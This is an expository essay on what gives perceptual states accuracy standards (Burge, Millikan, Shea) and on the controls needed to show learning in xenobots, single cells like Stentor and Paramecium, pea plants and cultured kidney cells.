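Burge rejects the attempt to explain accuracy by biological function. Suppose an animal's predator detector often goes off when there is no predator, and the extra running makes the animal stronger and more agile. The false alarms are inaccurate, but they help it survive. Burge calls this a "root mismatch" between error in representing and failure of biological function, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

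A defender of functions can accept that some mistakes are useful. If missing a predator is fatal and running away does little harm, selection will favour a detector that gives many false alarms. The alarm still represents a predator, because running was worthwhile as a way to escape predators. But this reply is weaker if much of the benefit came from the exercise itself.

Paul Pietroski's imaginary animals, the kimu, make the difficulty clearer. A mutation lets them see red, which they enjoy, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's new brain state represents the absence of snorf. Yet the kimu would join a crowd of snorf to see a red flag in the middle of it. Neander's theory gives the more natural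 answer, that the state represents red, because the mechanism responds to red. The example therefore counts against explaining accuracy by benefit, but it does not rule out every explanation by function.

Burge holds that perception is by its nature subject to a standard of accuracy. Coliva explains that this standard applies whether or not the perceiver is aware of it. But the past still matters on Burge's view, because what a perceptual state represents depends on patterns of causal relations with the surroundings. An animal's needs, such as eating and escaping danger, help determine which of the possible causes the state represents. So we can agree with Burge that inaccuracy isn't a failure of function and still not know what a new xenobot's states would represent.

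Burge relies on constancy as the evidence that a system has the function of representing things accurately. Springle (2019), in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, doubts that constancy is good evidence of this. A 1977 review by V. R. Carlson found that people's constancy depends on what the experimenter asks. People often give too small a size when asked how large a distant object looks, but may give too large a size when asked how large they think it really is. This suggests that the function of visual experience isn't simply to represent an object's real size, although partial constancy could still be an imperfect form of such representation.

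### Perception without accuracy

Springle suggests that if the purpose of perception is to guide action, perceptual states may be appropriate or inappropriate instead of accurate or inaccurate. Springle discusses Kathleen Akins's argument that our sense of temperature is a poor thermometer, because it exaggerates some changes and reflects how heat and cold affect the body more than it measures them.

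In a frog, a state that leads to snapping would be appropriate when the frog should snap. But we would still need to know what makes it the case that the frog should snap, and the obvious answers are its needs, its past or its goals. Judging states by appropriateness instead of accuracy does not by itself provide a standard for a xenobot.

Relational theorists of perception reject the first premise more completely. On their view, seeing a cup is a relation between a person and the cup, much as touching it is. Touching a cup is neither accurate nor inaccurate, and it can't happen without a cup. Hallucinating a cup is a different kind of state from seeing one, and mistakes arise in what people go on to believe or do. Burge disagrees and holds that a perceptual state can represent an object as present when there is none.

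James Gibson's ecological psychology also explains perception without inner pictures that might be false. Gibson held that animals pick up information in light, sound and touch about what their surroundings let them do, such as walk on a surface or squeeze through a gap. In his view, they misperceive mainly when they fail to pick up enough of this information.

If a relational or ecological theory is right, a system could perceive without having states that can be inaccurate, and the argument fails at its first step. These theories still have to distinguish perceiving from merely being affected, since a photodiode also stands in a relation to light. Gibson's answer depends on the fit between an animal and its habitat, so it may not apply to a xenobot, which has lived only in a dish.

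### A xenobot, a classifier and a random network

The accounts of function disagree most about systems that have only some of the relevant history. The table compares a basal xenobot, an image classifier that engineers have trained to label photographs, and an untrained network with random connection strengths.

| Source of the standard | Basal xenobot | Trained classifier | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|
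| Natural selection | In its cells only | No | No |
| Learning from feedback | If it can learn | Yes, if training counts | No |
| Design | No | Yes | No |
| Self-maintenance | If the response aids survival | No | No |
| Shea's task functions | If robust, and learned or useful for survival | Yes, if robust | No |
| Burge's accuracy standard | Only with constancy | Doubtful | No |

A xenobot's cells have proteins that selection favoured for responding to force, and these can malfunction. That doesn't mean the xenobot as a whole is malfunctioning when it speeds up. Millikan's theory does allow new things to inherit functions. An octopus may produce a skin pattern that no ancestor displayed, but the pattern still has the function of camouflage because selection favoured the mechanism that makes such patterns. If frog cells had a mechanism for adjusting movement to unfamiliar surroundings, a xenobot's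 response to vibration might inherit a function from it, but nobody has identified such a mechanism.

Other xenobot behaviours could have a function if they help the xenobot maintain itself. Blackiston and colleagues reported in 2021 that xenobots close up after a cut, and a wound that stayed open would be a failure by this standard. The response to vibration is a worse candidate, because swimming faster in a dish without food probably uses up energy sooner.

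Most accounts allow that the classifier can be wrong, but they may disagree about when. Suppose the people who label its training photographs mistake huskies for wolves. Training then keeps the settings that lead the classifier to label huskies "wolf". When it later labels a husky "wolf", it does what training favoured but not what its designers wanted. Burge's standard may not apply at all, because the classifier, like the camera, has no activities of its own for perception to guide.

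For language models, the question is whether training gives internal states functions that concern the world or only text. Training a model to predict the next word rewards it for matching text, whether or not the text is true. Developers then often train the model further on people's ratings of its answers. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argued in 2023 that this feedback can connect a model's internal states to the world in the way theories like Shea's require, because people can mark an answer down for being false. But people can only reward answers they believe or like. A model that repeats a common misconception may be doing what their ratings favoured, so the feedback leaves an ambiguity like the one about the frog's pellet.

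In 2023, Jacqueline Harding proposed that a state in a language model represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the state can misrepresent the property. Researchers can test these conditions by altering the state and checking whether the output changes as it would if the property itself had changed. They don't need to settle where functions come from, but they do need to specify the task.

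A random network has no standard of its own for what counts as a correct output. If it chooses among 1,000 labels, it will pick the correct one for about one photograph in 1,000, and its other choices count as errors only because we want it to label photographs. Engineers sometimes leave a random network untrained and train a second network on its activity. The combined system then has a function, and the random network's activity contributes to that function.

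By an enormous coincidence, a network's random settings could also exactly match those of a trained classifier, making the network a software version of Swampman. Because the two would have the same settings and give every photograph the same label, neither examining their settings nor testing their behaviour could distinguish them. On Shea's theory, only the trained classifier could misrepresent a husky as a wolf, until someone put the random network to use.

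### Stating the standard

Experimenters can establish what a system tracks without settling whether it can misperceive. If xenobots speed up in 80 of 100 trials with vibration and 20 of 100 without, they are sensitive to vibration, whatever their history. In signal detection theory, the 20 responses without vibration count as false alarms only because the experimenter chose vibration as the signal. If a lamp was warming the water in those 20 trials and the experimenter had instead chosen any disturbance as the signal, all 20 responses would be hits.

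Anyone who reports that xenobots "made 20 errors" should state the standard used to count them. The experimenter's scoring rule is adequate for measuring sensitivity. To claim that the xenobots misperceived, the experimenter would also have to explain why that standard is the xenobots' own, by pointing to something in their design, survival or past.

An experimenter could also try to create such a history. Suppose a xenobot received glucose each time it sped up during vibration, and never when it sped up in warm, still water. If the glucose taught it to speed up during vibration, speeding up in warm, still water would be an error by a standard that came from its own history.

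## What must be shown before changed behaviour counts as learning?

A xenobot that gets glucose whenever it speeds up during vibration might speed up more often each day without having learned anything. Glucose supplies energy, so a fed xenobot may swim faster. It may also have grown more cilia since the day before. To show that it learned, an experimenter has to show that it speeds up more often because speeding up brought glucose.

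### Learning and other lasting changes

*Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) defines learning broadly as a persistent, adaptive change in an organism's behaviour that depends on its experience. The paper notes that a purely behavioural definition also covers processes that nobody means by learning, such as maturation and passing changes in motivation. The word "adaptive" is also hard to apply to a xenobot, which has no evolutionary past to settle which changes are good for it. It is easier to drop the word and check the other possible causes of the changed behaviour one at a time.

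| Cause | What might have happened to a xenobot | One way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | It has run low on energy | See whether another stimulus still makes it speed up |
| Sensory adaptation | Its force-sensing proteins respond less after heavy use | See whether an unrelated stimulus restores the response |
| Damage | Strong vibration has torn off some cilia | Wait to see whether the response returns |
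| Growth | It has grown more cilia | Test untrained xenobots of the same age |
| Drift | Evaporation has made the water saltier | Film untrained xenobots at the same time |

A bare memory trace, such as the light-altered protein in some xenobots, differs from all of these because it may not affect behaviour. Some researchers would still call that trace a memory. Quanta Magazine's *What Can a Cell Remember?* (2025) describes an argument by Nikolay Kukushkin, a neuroscientist at New York University. If someone shocks a sea slug's tail and the slug pulls back harder the next day, neuroscientists say it remembers the shock. If someone then removes the neurons and keeps only those, there is no body to pull back, and neuroscientists speak instead of a "mechanism for a memory", although the neurons have not changed. Kukushkin thinks this is arbitrary, and suspects that behaviour became the definition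 of memory only because it was easy to measure. Sam Gershman, who led the review of single cells, goes further and counts a footprint as a memory.

Kukushkin's example shows that "behaviour" should include more than bodily movement. A neuron's behaviour can be the signals it sends, and its behaviour has changed if it sends more of them in response to the same input after training. Measuring those signals is also the only sensible way to test neurons on electrodes. A footprint is different because it has no responses that could change.

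Gunawardena (2022), in *Learning Outside the Brain*, proposes a definition with two conditions. The mutual information between the environment and the system must increase, and the system's internal representation of that information must be able to influence what it does later. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

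Here p(x, y) is the probability that the environment is in state x and the system is in state y, and p(x) and p(y) are the separate probabilities of those states. Suppose a laboratory shines the light on a random half of its xenobots with the light-sensitive protein, and the protein changes only in that half, in every xenobot. The two combinations that occur, lit with changed and unlit with unchanged, each have a probability of 0.5. Each adds 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25), or 0.5, so the protein carries 1 bit of information about the light. The protein therefore meets the condition about information, but it meets the condition about later behaviour only if it affects what the xenobot does.

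Many bacteria meet both conditions. They cut pieces out of an invading virus's genetic material, store them in their own genome, and use copies to recognise and destroy the virus if it returns. A vaccinated person also learns by Gunawardena's definition, even if they are never exposed to the disease. Under a strictly behavioural definition, we couldn't say they had learned until they were infected.

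The definition is less helpful for excluding fatigue. A tired muscle's state carries information about how hard it has worked and affects its next contraction. The definition excludes the muscle only because it requires a "representation", and Gunawardena concedes that a representation may be much harder to establish than an increase in information. Researchers know too little about what happens inside a xenobot to identify its representations, so they still need behavioural controls.

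### Habituation

Abramson and Levin recommend that anyone testing a new construct begin with habituation. It needs only one stimulus, and there are hundreds of published experiments for comparison. In 1966 Richard Thompson and William Alden Spencer listed nine features of habituation in animals, and in 2009 Catharine Rankin and colleagues revised the list and added a tenth:

1. The response declines as the stimulus repeats, and then levels off.
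2. The response recovers at least partly after a break. This is spontaneous recovery.
3. After several series of stimuli and recoveries, the decline becomes faster or larger. This is potentiation.
4. More frequent stimuli cause a faster or larger decline, and a faster recovery afterwards.
5. Weaker stimuli cause a faster or larger decline.
6. Stimuli that continue after the response has levelled off can delay its recovery.
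7. The decline extends to similar stimuli but not to very different ones. The second half of this is stimulus specificity.
8. A different and usually strong stimulus brings back the response to the original one. This is dishabituation.
9. Dishabituation weakens as the strong stimulus repeats.
10. Part of the decline may last for hours, days or weeks.

*Learning in Plants* notes that researchers must rule out sensory adaptation and motor fatigue before they can count a declining response as learning. For example, a short vibration might make xenobots speed up on 80 per cent of trials at first, but on only 20 per cent after 40 repetitions. If the figure is back to 75 per cent after an hour's rest, the vibration has probably not damaged them. But rest also relieves fatigue, so spontaneous recovery can't rule out fatigue without evidence from the other features of habituation.

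Stimulus specificity is better evidence. If a flash of light still makes the habituated xenobots speed up on most trials, they evidently have the energy to swim faster, so fatigue does not explain why they ignore the vibration. This result does not rule out adaptation in their vibration sensors, because light would act on different sensors.

For that reason the experimenter should vibrate the dish again straight after the flash. If the xenobots now respond on 60 per cent of trials, their vibration sensors must still be sending some signal. This is strong evidence against fatigue and sensor failure, but weaker evidence against partial adaptation, since the flash may have made the xenobots so excitable that even a faint signal was enough. Varying the rate of stimulation can help distinguish habituation from these alternatives. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* lists faster recovery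 after more frequent stimulation among the standard features of habituation, and neither tired cilia nor worn-out sensors would be expected to recover sooner after more intensive use.

Researchers have applied these tests to *Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond organism about a millimetre long. It contracts into a ball when someone taps its dish, but stops contracting if the taps continue. Rajan and Marshall (2024) note that habituated cells still contract when tapped harder or exposed to light, so they are not too tired to contract. The response to the harder tap also shows that they can still sense taps, though perhaps less well than before.

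In a single cell, habituation and sensory adaptation may involve the same parts. *A complex hierarchy of avoidance behaviours in a single-cell eukaryote* (Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena 2019) describes membrane channels that open in response to force and play a key role in the cell's habituation. Potentiation, which is faster habituation after recovery from an earlier series of stimuli, is therefore especially useful for distinguishing the two. In 1969 David Wood found that *Stentor* cells that had recovered from one series of taps habituated faster to the next. A sensor that had only adapted and then recovered would have responded to the second series as it did to the first, so something in the cell must have outlasted the recovery.

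The criteria do not identify a mechanism. Pesheva, in *How Cells Habituate*, reports on computer models of molecular networks, four of which reproduced hallmarks of habituation in animals. Each network had two stores of information, one of which faded much faster than the other. Real cells may also learn through a different mechanism from animals. *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that drugs that blocked protein production sped up learning in *Stentor*, the opposite of their effect in animals.

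These tests can be used on a subject that can respond in only a few ways. Mealworm pupae can't feed, crawl or mate, but they can contract their abdomens. *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)* reports that these contractions habituated to both light and vibration.

Habituation also limits how long later experiments can run. Abramson and Levin give the example of a construct that takes 40 trials to habituate to a light, where habituation means ten trials in a row without a response. The light should therefore remain a strong stimulus for about 30 trials, and a longer conditioning experiment could fail just because the construct had stopped responding to the light.

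### Classical conditioning

To test classical conditioning, an experimenter needs a cue that has little effect at first (the conditioned stimulus) and an outcome that reliably produces a response (the unconditioned stimulus). For a xenobot, the cue might be a dim light and the outcome a mild shock that makes it speed up. If the light comes just before the shock on every trial, a xenobot that learns the connection should start to speed up at the light.

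The light should go off before the shock begins, so the experimenter can see the response to the light by itself. Trials should be far enough apart to avoid fatigue and sensory adaptation. Abramson and Levin recommend several control groups for the first demonstration. The percentages below are invented to show how the comparison works. They show how often xenobots speed up when the light comes on, or at the matching moment in the blank group.

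| Group | What it gets | What it checks | Speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | Light, then shock | Whether the response develops | 70% |
| Unpaired | The same lights and shocks, separately | Whether the pairing matters | 30% |
| Light only | Light | Whether light alone comes to have an effect | 10% |
| Shock only | Shock | Whether the shock keeps working | No light |
| Blank | Neither | How often xenobots speed up anyway | 10% |

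Only the difference of 40 percentage points between the paired and unpaired groups is evidence that the xenobots linked the light with the shock. The difference between the paired and light-only groups is 60 points, but the unpaired group also responds 20 points more than the light-only group, presumably because shocks make xenobots more reactive to everything. This kind of increase, which does not depend on linking two events, is called sensitisation.

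The unpaired group's trials must be timed carefully to match the paired group's. Suppose the paired group has ten trials, ten minutes apart. The unpaired group gets one stimulus per trial instead of two, so it needs 20 trials, and Abramson and Levin halve the interval to five minutes. They recommend the order ABBA BAAB, where A is the light and B is the shock. The lights then fall on trials 1, 4, 6 and 7, with gaps of 15, 10 and 5 minutes, which average ten minutes, as in the paired group.

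In this order, three of every four lights come five minutes before a shock, and a slow learner might treat those as pairings. Gunawardena reports that in animals there is no fixed limit on the delay between cue and outcome, and that the speed of learning depends roughly on the ratio of the time between outcomes to that delay. If the light comes on one second before the shock in the paired group, the ratio is 600. In the unpaired group it is only about 2, so any learning from these accidental pairings should be slow. Nobody knows whether the same rule would hold for xenobots.

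Unpaired subjects may also learn that the light means no shock is coming, which would lower their response and exaggerate the difference between the groups. In the 1960s the psychologist Robert Rescorla devised a control for this, in which the outcome is equally likely with and without the cue. Light and shock sometimes coincide, but the light does not help to predict the shock. Animals trained this way do not learn to respond to the cue, even though they experienced some pairings.

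Experimenters can also use each subject as its own control by pairing a red light with shock and presenting a blue light without it. A xenobot that comes to respond more to red may have learned the connection, or red light may just affect it more. Experimenters can check by reversing the colours, so that blue comes before the shock and red does not. If the stronger response moves from red to blue, the colour itself can't explain it. Abramson and Levin consider the combination of separate groups and two cues the strongest evidence of learning.

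Even animals with brains can fail such tests. Flatworms were well known in twentieth-century conditioning research. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* describes an attempt to condition them with both historical and modern methods. In one experiment, 18 worms received weak ultraviolet light, which flatworms can detect with their skin, followed by shocks. Their responses to the light did not increase over five blocks of training; the average change was −0.07 responses per block (95 per cent confidence interval −0.22 to 0.08). A similar result in xenobots would at least put an upper limit on how fast they learned under those conditions.

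### When no stimulus is neutral

An experimenter may not find a neutral cue. A xenobot might ignore dim light because it can't detect it, and every stimulus it can detect might already make it speed up. Abramson and Levin suggest alpha conditioning, which pairs a stimulus that causes a weak response with one that causes a strong one. If a gentle vibration regularly comes before a violent one, a xenobot that links them should start to respond strongly to the gentle one.

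Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* describes an experiment by Gershman's laboratory. The team gave *Stentor coeruleus* a weak tap, followed one second later by a strong one, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. Over about the first ten pairs, the cells began to contract more readily at the weak tap, but this response faded with further repetition.

Alpha conditioning would produce this rise, but so would sensitisation, since strong taps might make the cells more responsive to any tap. Separating the two requires a control group that receives the same number of weak and strong taps, but unpaired. The article does not mention such a group. The later decline looks like habituation, so the experiment may have recorded two opposing processes.

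### Operant conditioning

In operant conditioning, the subject's own behaviour determines what happens next, which makes it easier to mistake another effect for learning. In 1940 J. W. French found that *Paramecium* got faster at escaping from a narrow tube by swimming downwards, and seemed to have learned the way out. But in 1994 Hinkle and Wood found that *Stentor* in a similar tube also swam downwards more often over time, even when the exit was at the top. The cells' behaviour changed with time in the tube, whether or not the change helped them escape.

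One solution is to train an arbitrary response, which a subject would almost never make without training, such as a rat pressing a lever ten times for each pellet. Abramson and Levin argue that standard control groups are then unnecessary. They reserve the word "operant" for such responses and call other behaviour that depends on its consequences "instrumental", although most textbooks don't make the distinction. By their standard, a sea slug that keeps its head to the left to avoid punishment has not shown operant learning. It would also have to adjust how fast or how long it turns its head when the reward depends on it.

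Swimming is not an arbitrary behaviour for a xenobot, but it would come closer to being arbitrary if an experimenter could use the same reward to teach some xenobots to swim faster and others to swim more slowly.

Another solution is a yoked control. Each trained xenobot has a partner in a separate dish. Whenever the trained xenobot earns glucose, the partner gets the same amount, whatever the partner is doing, so only the trained xenobot's behaviour controls the feeding. If the trained xenobots speed up more than their partners, the glucose alone doesn't seem to explain the difference.

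In 1964 the psychologist Russell Church showed that yoked controls can still mislead when individuals differ. Suppose that half of all xenobots are sensitive to glucose and swim 2 units faster for each dose, the other half are unaffected, and none of them learns. In the trained group, the sensitive xenobots speed up, so they earn 10 doses and gain 20 units, while the insensitive ones earn 2 doses and gain nothing. Their average gain is 10. Each yoked partner gets the same number of doses as its trained xenobot, so half the partners get 10 and half get 2. But a partner is equally likely to be sensitive whichever number it gets, so the partners gain only 6 on average. The trained group gains more because its sensitive members earned the most doses.

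Rewarding opposite responses in two groups avoids much of this problem. The experimenter could give glucose to half of the xenobots for turning left and to the other half for turning right. Extra energy might make them all turn more often, but it should not make each group favour the direction for which it was rewarded.

Finding a reward is harder, because a preferred chemical may lose its effect once the xenobot has had enough, and delivering it can disturb the water. For early experiments, Abramson and Levin recommend escape training, in which the reward for the right response is a break from a mild shock. But if current acts directly on a xenobot's cilia, as it does on those of *Paramecium*, the xenobot might swim in a different direction during a shock without having learned to escape it.

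Explaining learning by reward can also be circular. If a reward is whatever makes a response more frequent, we can't explain the increase by saying that the subject received a reward. In 1950, the psychologist Paul Meehl proposed checking that the same thing also strengthens other responses. If we can use glucose to train xenobots to turn left and also to slow down, we have good reason to call it a reward.

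### Prediction error and blocking

Two events can occur together many times without a subject learning to connect them. In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that one cue came before a shock, then continued the training with a second cue added to the first. The rats learned little about the second cue, although it now came before every shock. Kamin called this blocking, and suggested that animals learn when an outcome surprises them. On this account, the rats learned little about the second cue because the first already led them to expect the shock.

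In 1972 Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a formula for how much a subject learns about each cue on a trial:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the connection between a cue and the outcome, and ΔV is the change in V. λ is the greatest total strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present. The prediction error, λ − ΣV, is how far the outcome exceeded what the cues predicted. The learning rate αβ depends on how noticeable the cue is (α) and how effective the outcome is (β). Gunawardena writes the rate as a single number.

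Suppose a xenobot follows the rule, with αβ equal to 0.2 for every cue and λ equal to 1. In the first phase, it gets ten pairings of light with shock. V for the light rises by 0.2 × (1 − 0), or 0.2, on the first trial and by 0.2 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.16, on the second. The prediction error shrinks to 80 per cent of its previous size with each trial, so after ten trials V is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.893.

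In the second phase, light and vibration come together before the shock for another ten trials. The prediction error starts at 0.107. On the first of these trials, each cue gains 0.2 × 0.107, or about 0.021. Because both cues gain, the error shrinks to 60 per cent of its size on each trial. By the end, the two cues have split almost all of the 0.107 equally, and V for the vibration is 0.053.

A xenobot that skipped the first phase would start the second with a prediction error of 1. The two cues would share nearly all of it, and V for the vibration would reach 0.497.

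| Training | Light after phase 1 | Light after phase 2 | Vibration after phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light first, then both | 0.893 | 0.946 | 0.053 |
| Both from the start | 0 | 0.497 | 0.497 |

Both xenobots had ten pairings of vibration with shock, so a system that only counted pairings would respond equally to the vibration in both. A ninefold difference in V would be a clear sign of learning from prediction error. In a real experiment, the comparison group should also get ten pairings in the first phase, but with a third cue, such as a chemical. Otherwise the pretrained xenobots will have had twice as many shocks, and might learn less in the second phase because they have habituated to them.

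Other mechanisms could still imitate blocking. Perhaps learning uses up a limited supply of some molecule in xenobots, and learning about the light leaves little for the vibration. The experimenter could test this by making the shock stronger in the second phase. If λ rises to 1.5 and the learning rate stays the same, the formula predicts that V for the vibration will reach about 0.30, because the stronger shock is a surprise. A xenobot that has little of the molecule left should still learn almost nothing about the vibration. Kamin found that rats learn about the added cue when the shock becomes stronger.

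A few lines of code also reproduce blocking. The program stores one number for each cue and adjusts those numbers with the formula after each trial. It has no sensors and no experience of light or shock. Finding blocking in a xenobot would therefore be good evidence about its learning rule, but not evidence that it perceives the light or minds the shock.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule doesn't describe everything that animals learn, either. A rabbit that hears a tone before a puff of air to the eye learns to blink when the puff is due. The rule doesn't represent time within a trial, so a subject could show blocking without learning when the puff will come.

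### Stentor and the wrong species

Jennings studied *Stentor roeselii*, which anchors itself to debris in ponds and draws in food with its cilia. When Jennings squirted an irritating red dye at a cell, it first bent away. If the dye kept coming, the cell reversed the beat of its cilia to drive the water off, and then contracted. About half a minute later it stretched out again, and if it met more dye it contracted at once, without repeating the earlier steps. After several contractions, the cell let go of its anchor and swam away. Jennings thought experience had changed the cell, and argued that fatigue was not the cause.

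In 1967 Reynierse and Walsh tried to repeat Jennings's work but couldn't obtain *S. roeselii*. They used *S. coeruleus* instead, which strongly prefers to swim freely, and it swam off soon after the dye arrived. They also treated Jennings's observations as classical conditioning and used a needle prod as the cue. Specialists came to regard Jennings's results as impossible to reproduce.

Dexter and colleagues obtained the right species and published a new test in 2019. The dye rarely had any effect, so they used tiny plastic beads in a solution containing sodium azide, a poison. Few cells went through the whole sequence, but the responses followed a clear order. Of 44 cells that both contracted and showed a milder response, either bending away or changing their cilia, 40 showed the milder response first. If the order were random, about 22 would have done so. All 44 cells that detached had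 contracted beforehand.

This vindicated Jennings as an observer. Whether the cells learned is less clear, and Dexter and colleagues describe the behaviour as distinct from habituation and conditioning. They did not watch each cell undisturbed for a fixed period, although only 10 of 70 cells had bent, changed their cilia or contracted before the first pulse. They also couldn't tell whether the cells were responding to each new pulse or to azide building up in the water. A cell with no memory might bend at a low dose and contract at a higher one. To test this, an experimenter could expose fresh cells to the final dose all at once. If they contracted without bending first, the rising dose might explain why the original cells bent before they contracted.

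One part of the sequence shows no sign of memory. After each contraction, a cell had about a 50 per cent chance of detaching, however many times it had contracted before. At that rate, about 22 of the original 44 cells should remain after one contraction and 11 after two, and the data fit this pattern closely. If each contraction reduced a cell's tolerance, its chance of detaching should have risen. Differences between cells could hide such a rise, because the cells that remained longest may have been the most tolerant from the start.

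### Gelber's Paramecium

In 1952 the psychologist Beatrice Gelber reported that *Paramecium* could learn to approach a wire. Gelber coated the wire with bacteria, which *Paramecium* eats, and dipped it into the culture for 15 seconds on every third trial. Later, more trained than untrained cells clung to a clean wire. In a second experiment, cells exposed only to clean wires showed no such change, so exposure to the wire alone was not enough to produce it.

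The psychologist Donald Jensen objected that the training might only have left bacteria in the water near the wire, which would attract *Paramecium* there without any learning. He found large numbers of bacteria at that spot. Gelber replied that stirring between trials should have spread them out, and that Jensen had used far more bacteria than she had. When Katz and Deterline repeated the training in 1958 and stirred the culture vigorously after the last trial, the cells no longer gathered at the wire.

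In defence of Gelber, Gershman and colleagues suggest that stirring taught the cells that food was no longer linked to the wire, much as extra shocks weaken a rat's response to a cue that no longer predicts them. This seems strained, because Rescorla's animals received the extra shocks throughout training, whereas Katz and Deterline stirred once. The psychologist James McConnell argued more simply in 1966 that even a well-trained rat might not run a maze if someone had just shaken it. Katz and Deterline also counted cells near the wire, while Gelber counted those that clung to it.

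Other results fit Gelber's view better. Trained cells did not approach the wire in the dark, which is hard to explain if bacteria in the water were attracting them. They kept the response for three hours when training trials were widely spaced, but not when the trials came in quick succession. Gershman and colleagues conclude that the experiments were convincing, though limited. *The Scientist* reports that some *Paramecium* biologists still resist the idea that single cells can learn.

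By Abramson and Levin's standards, Gelber's two original experiments lacked a crucial group, one that received the bacteria and the wire at separate times. Gelber could also have moved the cells. If trained cells still clung to a clean wire in fresh water, the change was in the cells, whereas if untrained cells clung to it in water from a training session, Jensen was right. In 1979 Hennessey and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment, in which they trained *Paramecium* to respond to vibration. They found no learning when they used Rescorla's control, in which the cue did not predict the outcome. This is stronger evidence for conditioning in a single cell than Gelber's experiments.

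### Pea plants in a maze

In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported that pea seedlings could learn by association. They grew the seedlings in Y-shaped mazes. During three days of training, a fan blew on each seedling before a light came on, either from the same arm of the maze as the light or from the opposite one. They then tested the seedlings with only the fan. The trained seedlings' direction of growth depended on the fan's position, but the fan did not affect untrained seedlings.

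It was a good choice to train one group of peas with the fan and light on the same side and another with them on opposite sides. If wind attracted or repelled peas, it should have had the same effect on both groups. If the seedlings had learned where the light would appear, the first group should have grown towards the fan and the second away from it.

Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants and published the results in 2020. The person who scored the plants did not know how each had been trained, and Markel found no evidence of learning. Gagliano and colleagues replied that Markel's procedure was unsuitable for testing for learning, and Markel defended the replication. Gershman and colleagues cite the exchange as part of a continuing controversy.

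Markel's result is hard to dismiss because the study used larger samples and blind scoring. Chance can produce a striking result in a small group, and judging growth direction can be subjective. A further replication could leave less room for dispute by including seedlings that receive light without wind. If light alone did not reliably steer their growth, it would be too weak to teach them anything, and a failure to respond to the fan would be weak evidence about whether peas can learn.

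## Have biobots, cells in dishes or gels been shown to learn?

Michael Levin said in an IAI TV interview, *Michael Levin*, that his group has "found memory and learning capacity in cells and tissues". For biobots, the published evidence supports memory much better than learning, and no one appears to have reported a successful conditioning experiment on one. Neurons grown on electrodes have come closer to demonstrating learning by improving at a video game. A gel with no living parts has also improved at that game, so its results help us interpret the neurons' improvement.

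### Xenobots that record what happened to them

In 2021, Blackiston's team injected frog embryos with RNA for a protein that glows green until blue light turns it permanently red. They made xenobots from the embryos and let ten of them swim in a dish with one lit spot. Two hours later, three glowed red, which showed that they had visited the spot. The protein was not connected to the cilia that xenobots use to swim, so the experiment produced a memory trace but did not test learning.

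In a 2026 preprint, Pai, Traer, Sperry, Zeng and Levin looked for traces of past exposure that xenobots form without an added protein. According to the abstract, which Cowing reproduces, they briefly exposed basal xenobots either to ATP, a molecule that carries energy within cells and signals between them, or to an extract of frog embryo cells. The abstract reports that both exposures changed how the xenobots behaved and left "long-term, stimulus-specific" memories. When the team filmed the flow of water around the xenobots, they tested four with the extract and five with ATP.

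Whether the xenobots learned anything depends on which changes lasted. The abstract reports that their behaviour changed after a brief exposure, but its evidence for long-term memory is changes in gene activity and physiology. It also describes altered calcium signals. It does not report that the xenobots still swam differently when the team measured the lasting changes, or that they had begun to respond differently to anything.

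The difference between the two traces is weak evidence of learning. It shows that the cells react differently to two chemicals, which they could do by having different receptors for them. Sunburn and frostbite also leave different lasting changes in skin. Damaged cells leak ATP, and the extract is the contents of broken cells, so both exposures might trigger an injury response that evolved in frogs.

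To test for learning, the team could rinse the xenobots, wait a day, and then give ATP both to those previously exposed to it and to those given only plain water. If 60 per cent of the exposed xenobots changed course and 30 per cent of the others did, the first exposure would have altered a later response. Further controls could show whether the exposure had only made the xenobots more excitable.

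The response to vibration is not evidence of learning either, because the xenobots that Pai and colleagues tested went back to circling when the vibration stopped. Electric shock has produced changes that continue after the stimulus. *Toward Controlling Biology with Language* (Le, Blackiston and colleagues, 2026) used 155 archived recordings to compare each xenobot's behaviour before and after a single electrical pulse. Longer pulses stopped the xenobots, while short ones left them moving, sometimes faster. The length of the pulse did not affect which way they turned, or whether a resting xenobot began to move.

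A change after one pulse may be a direct effect of the current, and a xenobot that stops may be injured. The recordings are still useful for choosing the shock in a conditioning experiment. Short pulses are the better candidate because, with long ones, an experimenter could not easily tell whether a xenobot had learned to stop or had been damaged by the shocks.

### Spaced pulses in kidney cells

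People usually remember more when they space out their study than when they cram. The Scientist's *Non neuronal cells can remember certain stimuli* describes the same effect in the sea slug *Aplysia*. Eric Kandel's team found that a single stimulus left a memory lasting minutes, while repeated, spaced training left one lasting days to weeks.

In 2024, Nikolay Kukushkin and colleagues looked for this spacing effect in human cells, including a line derived from an embryonic kidney. They gave the cells a gene for luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, and linked it to a genetic switch that the protein CREB turns on. Neurons use CREB to form long-term memories, so the glow showed when the same machinery was active in a kidney cell. Four three-minute pulses of chemicals that activate this machinery, with breaks between them, produced a stronger and longer-lasting glow than a single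 pulse. The spacing effect disappeared when the team blocked either CREB or ERK, an enzyme that works with it.

Four three-minute pulses deliver four times as much chemical as one, so comparing the two is not enough to show that spacing matters. The fair comparison is with a single 12-minute pulse. New York University, where Kukushkin works, said when it announced the study that spaced pulses had more effect than the same treatment given all at once.

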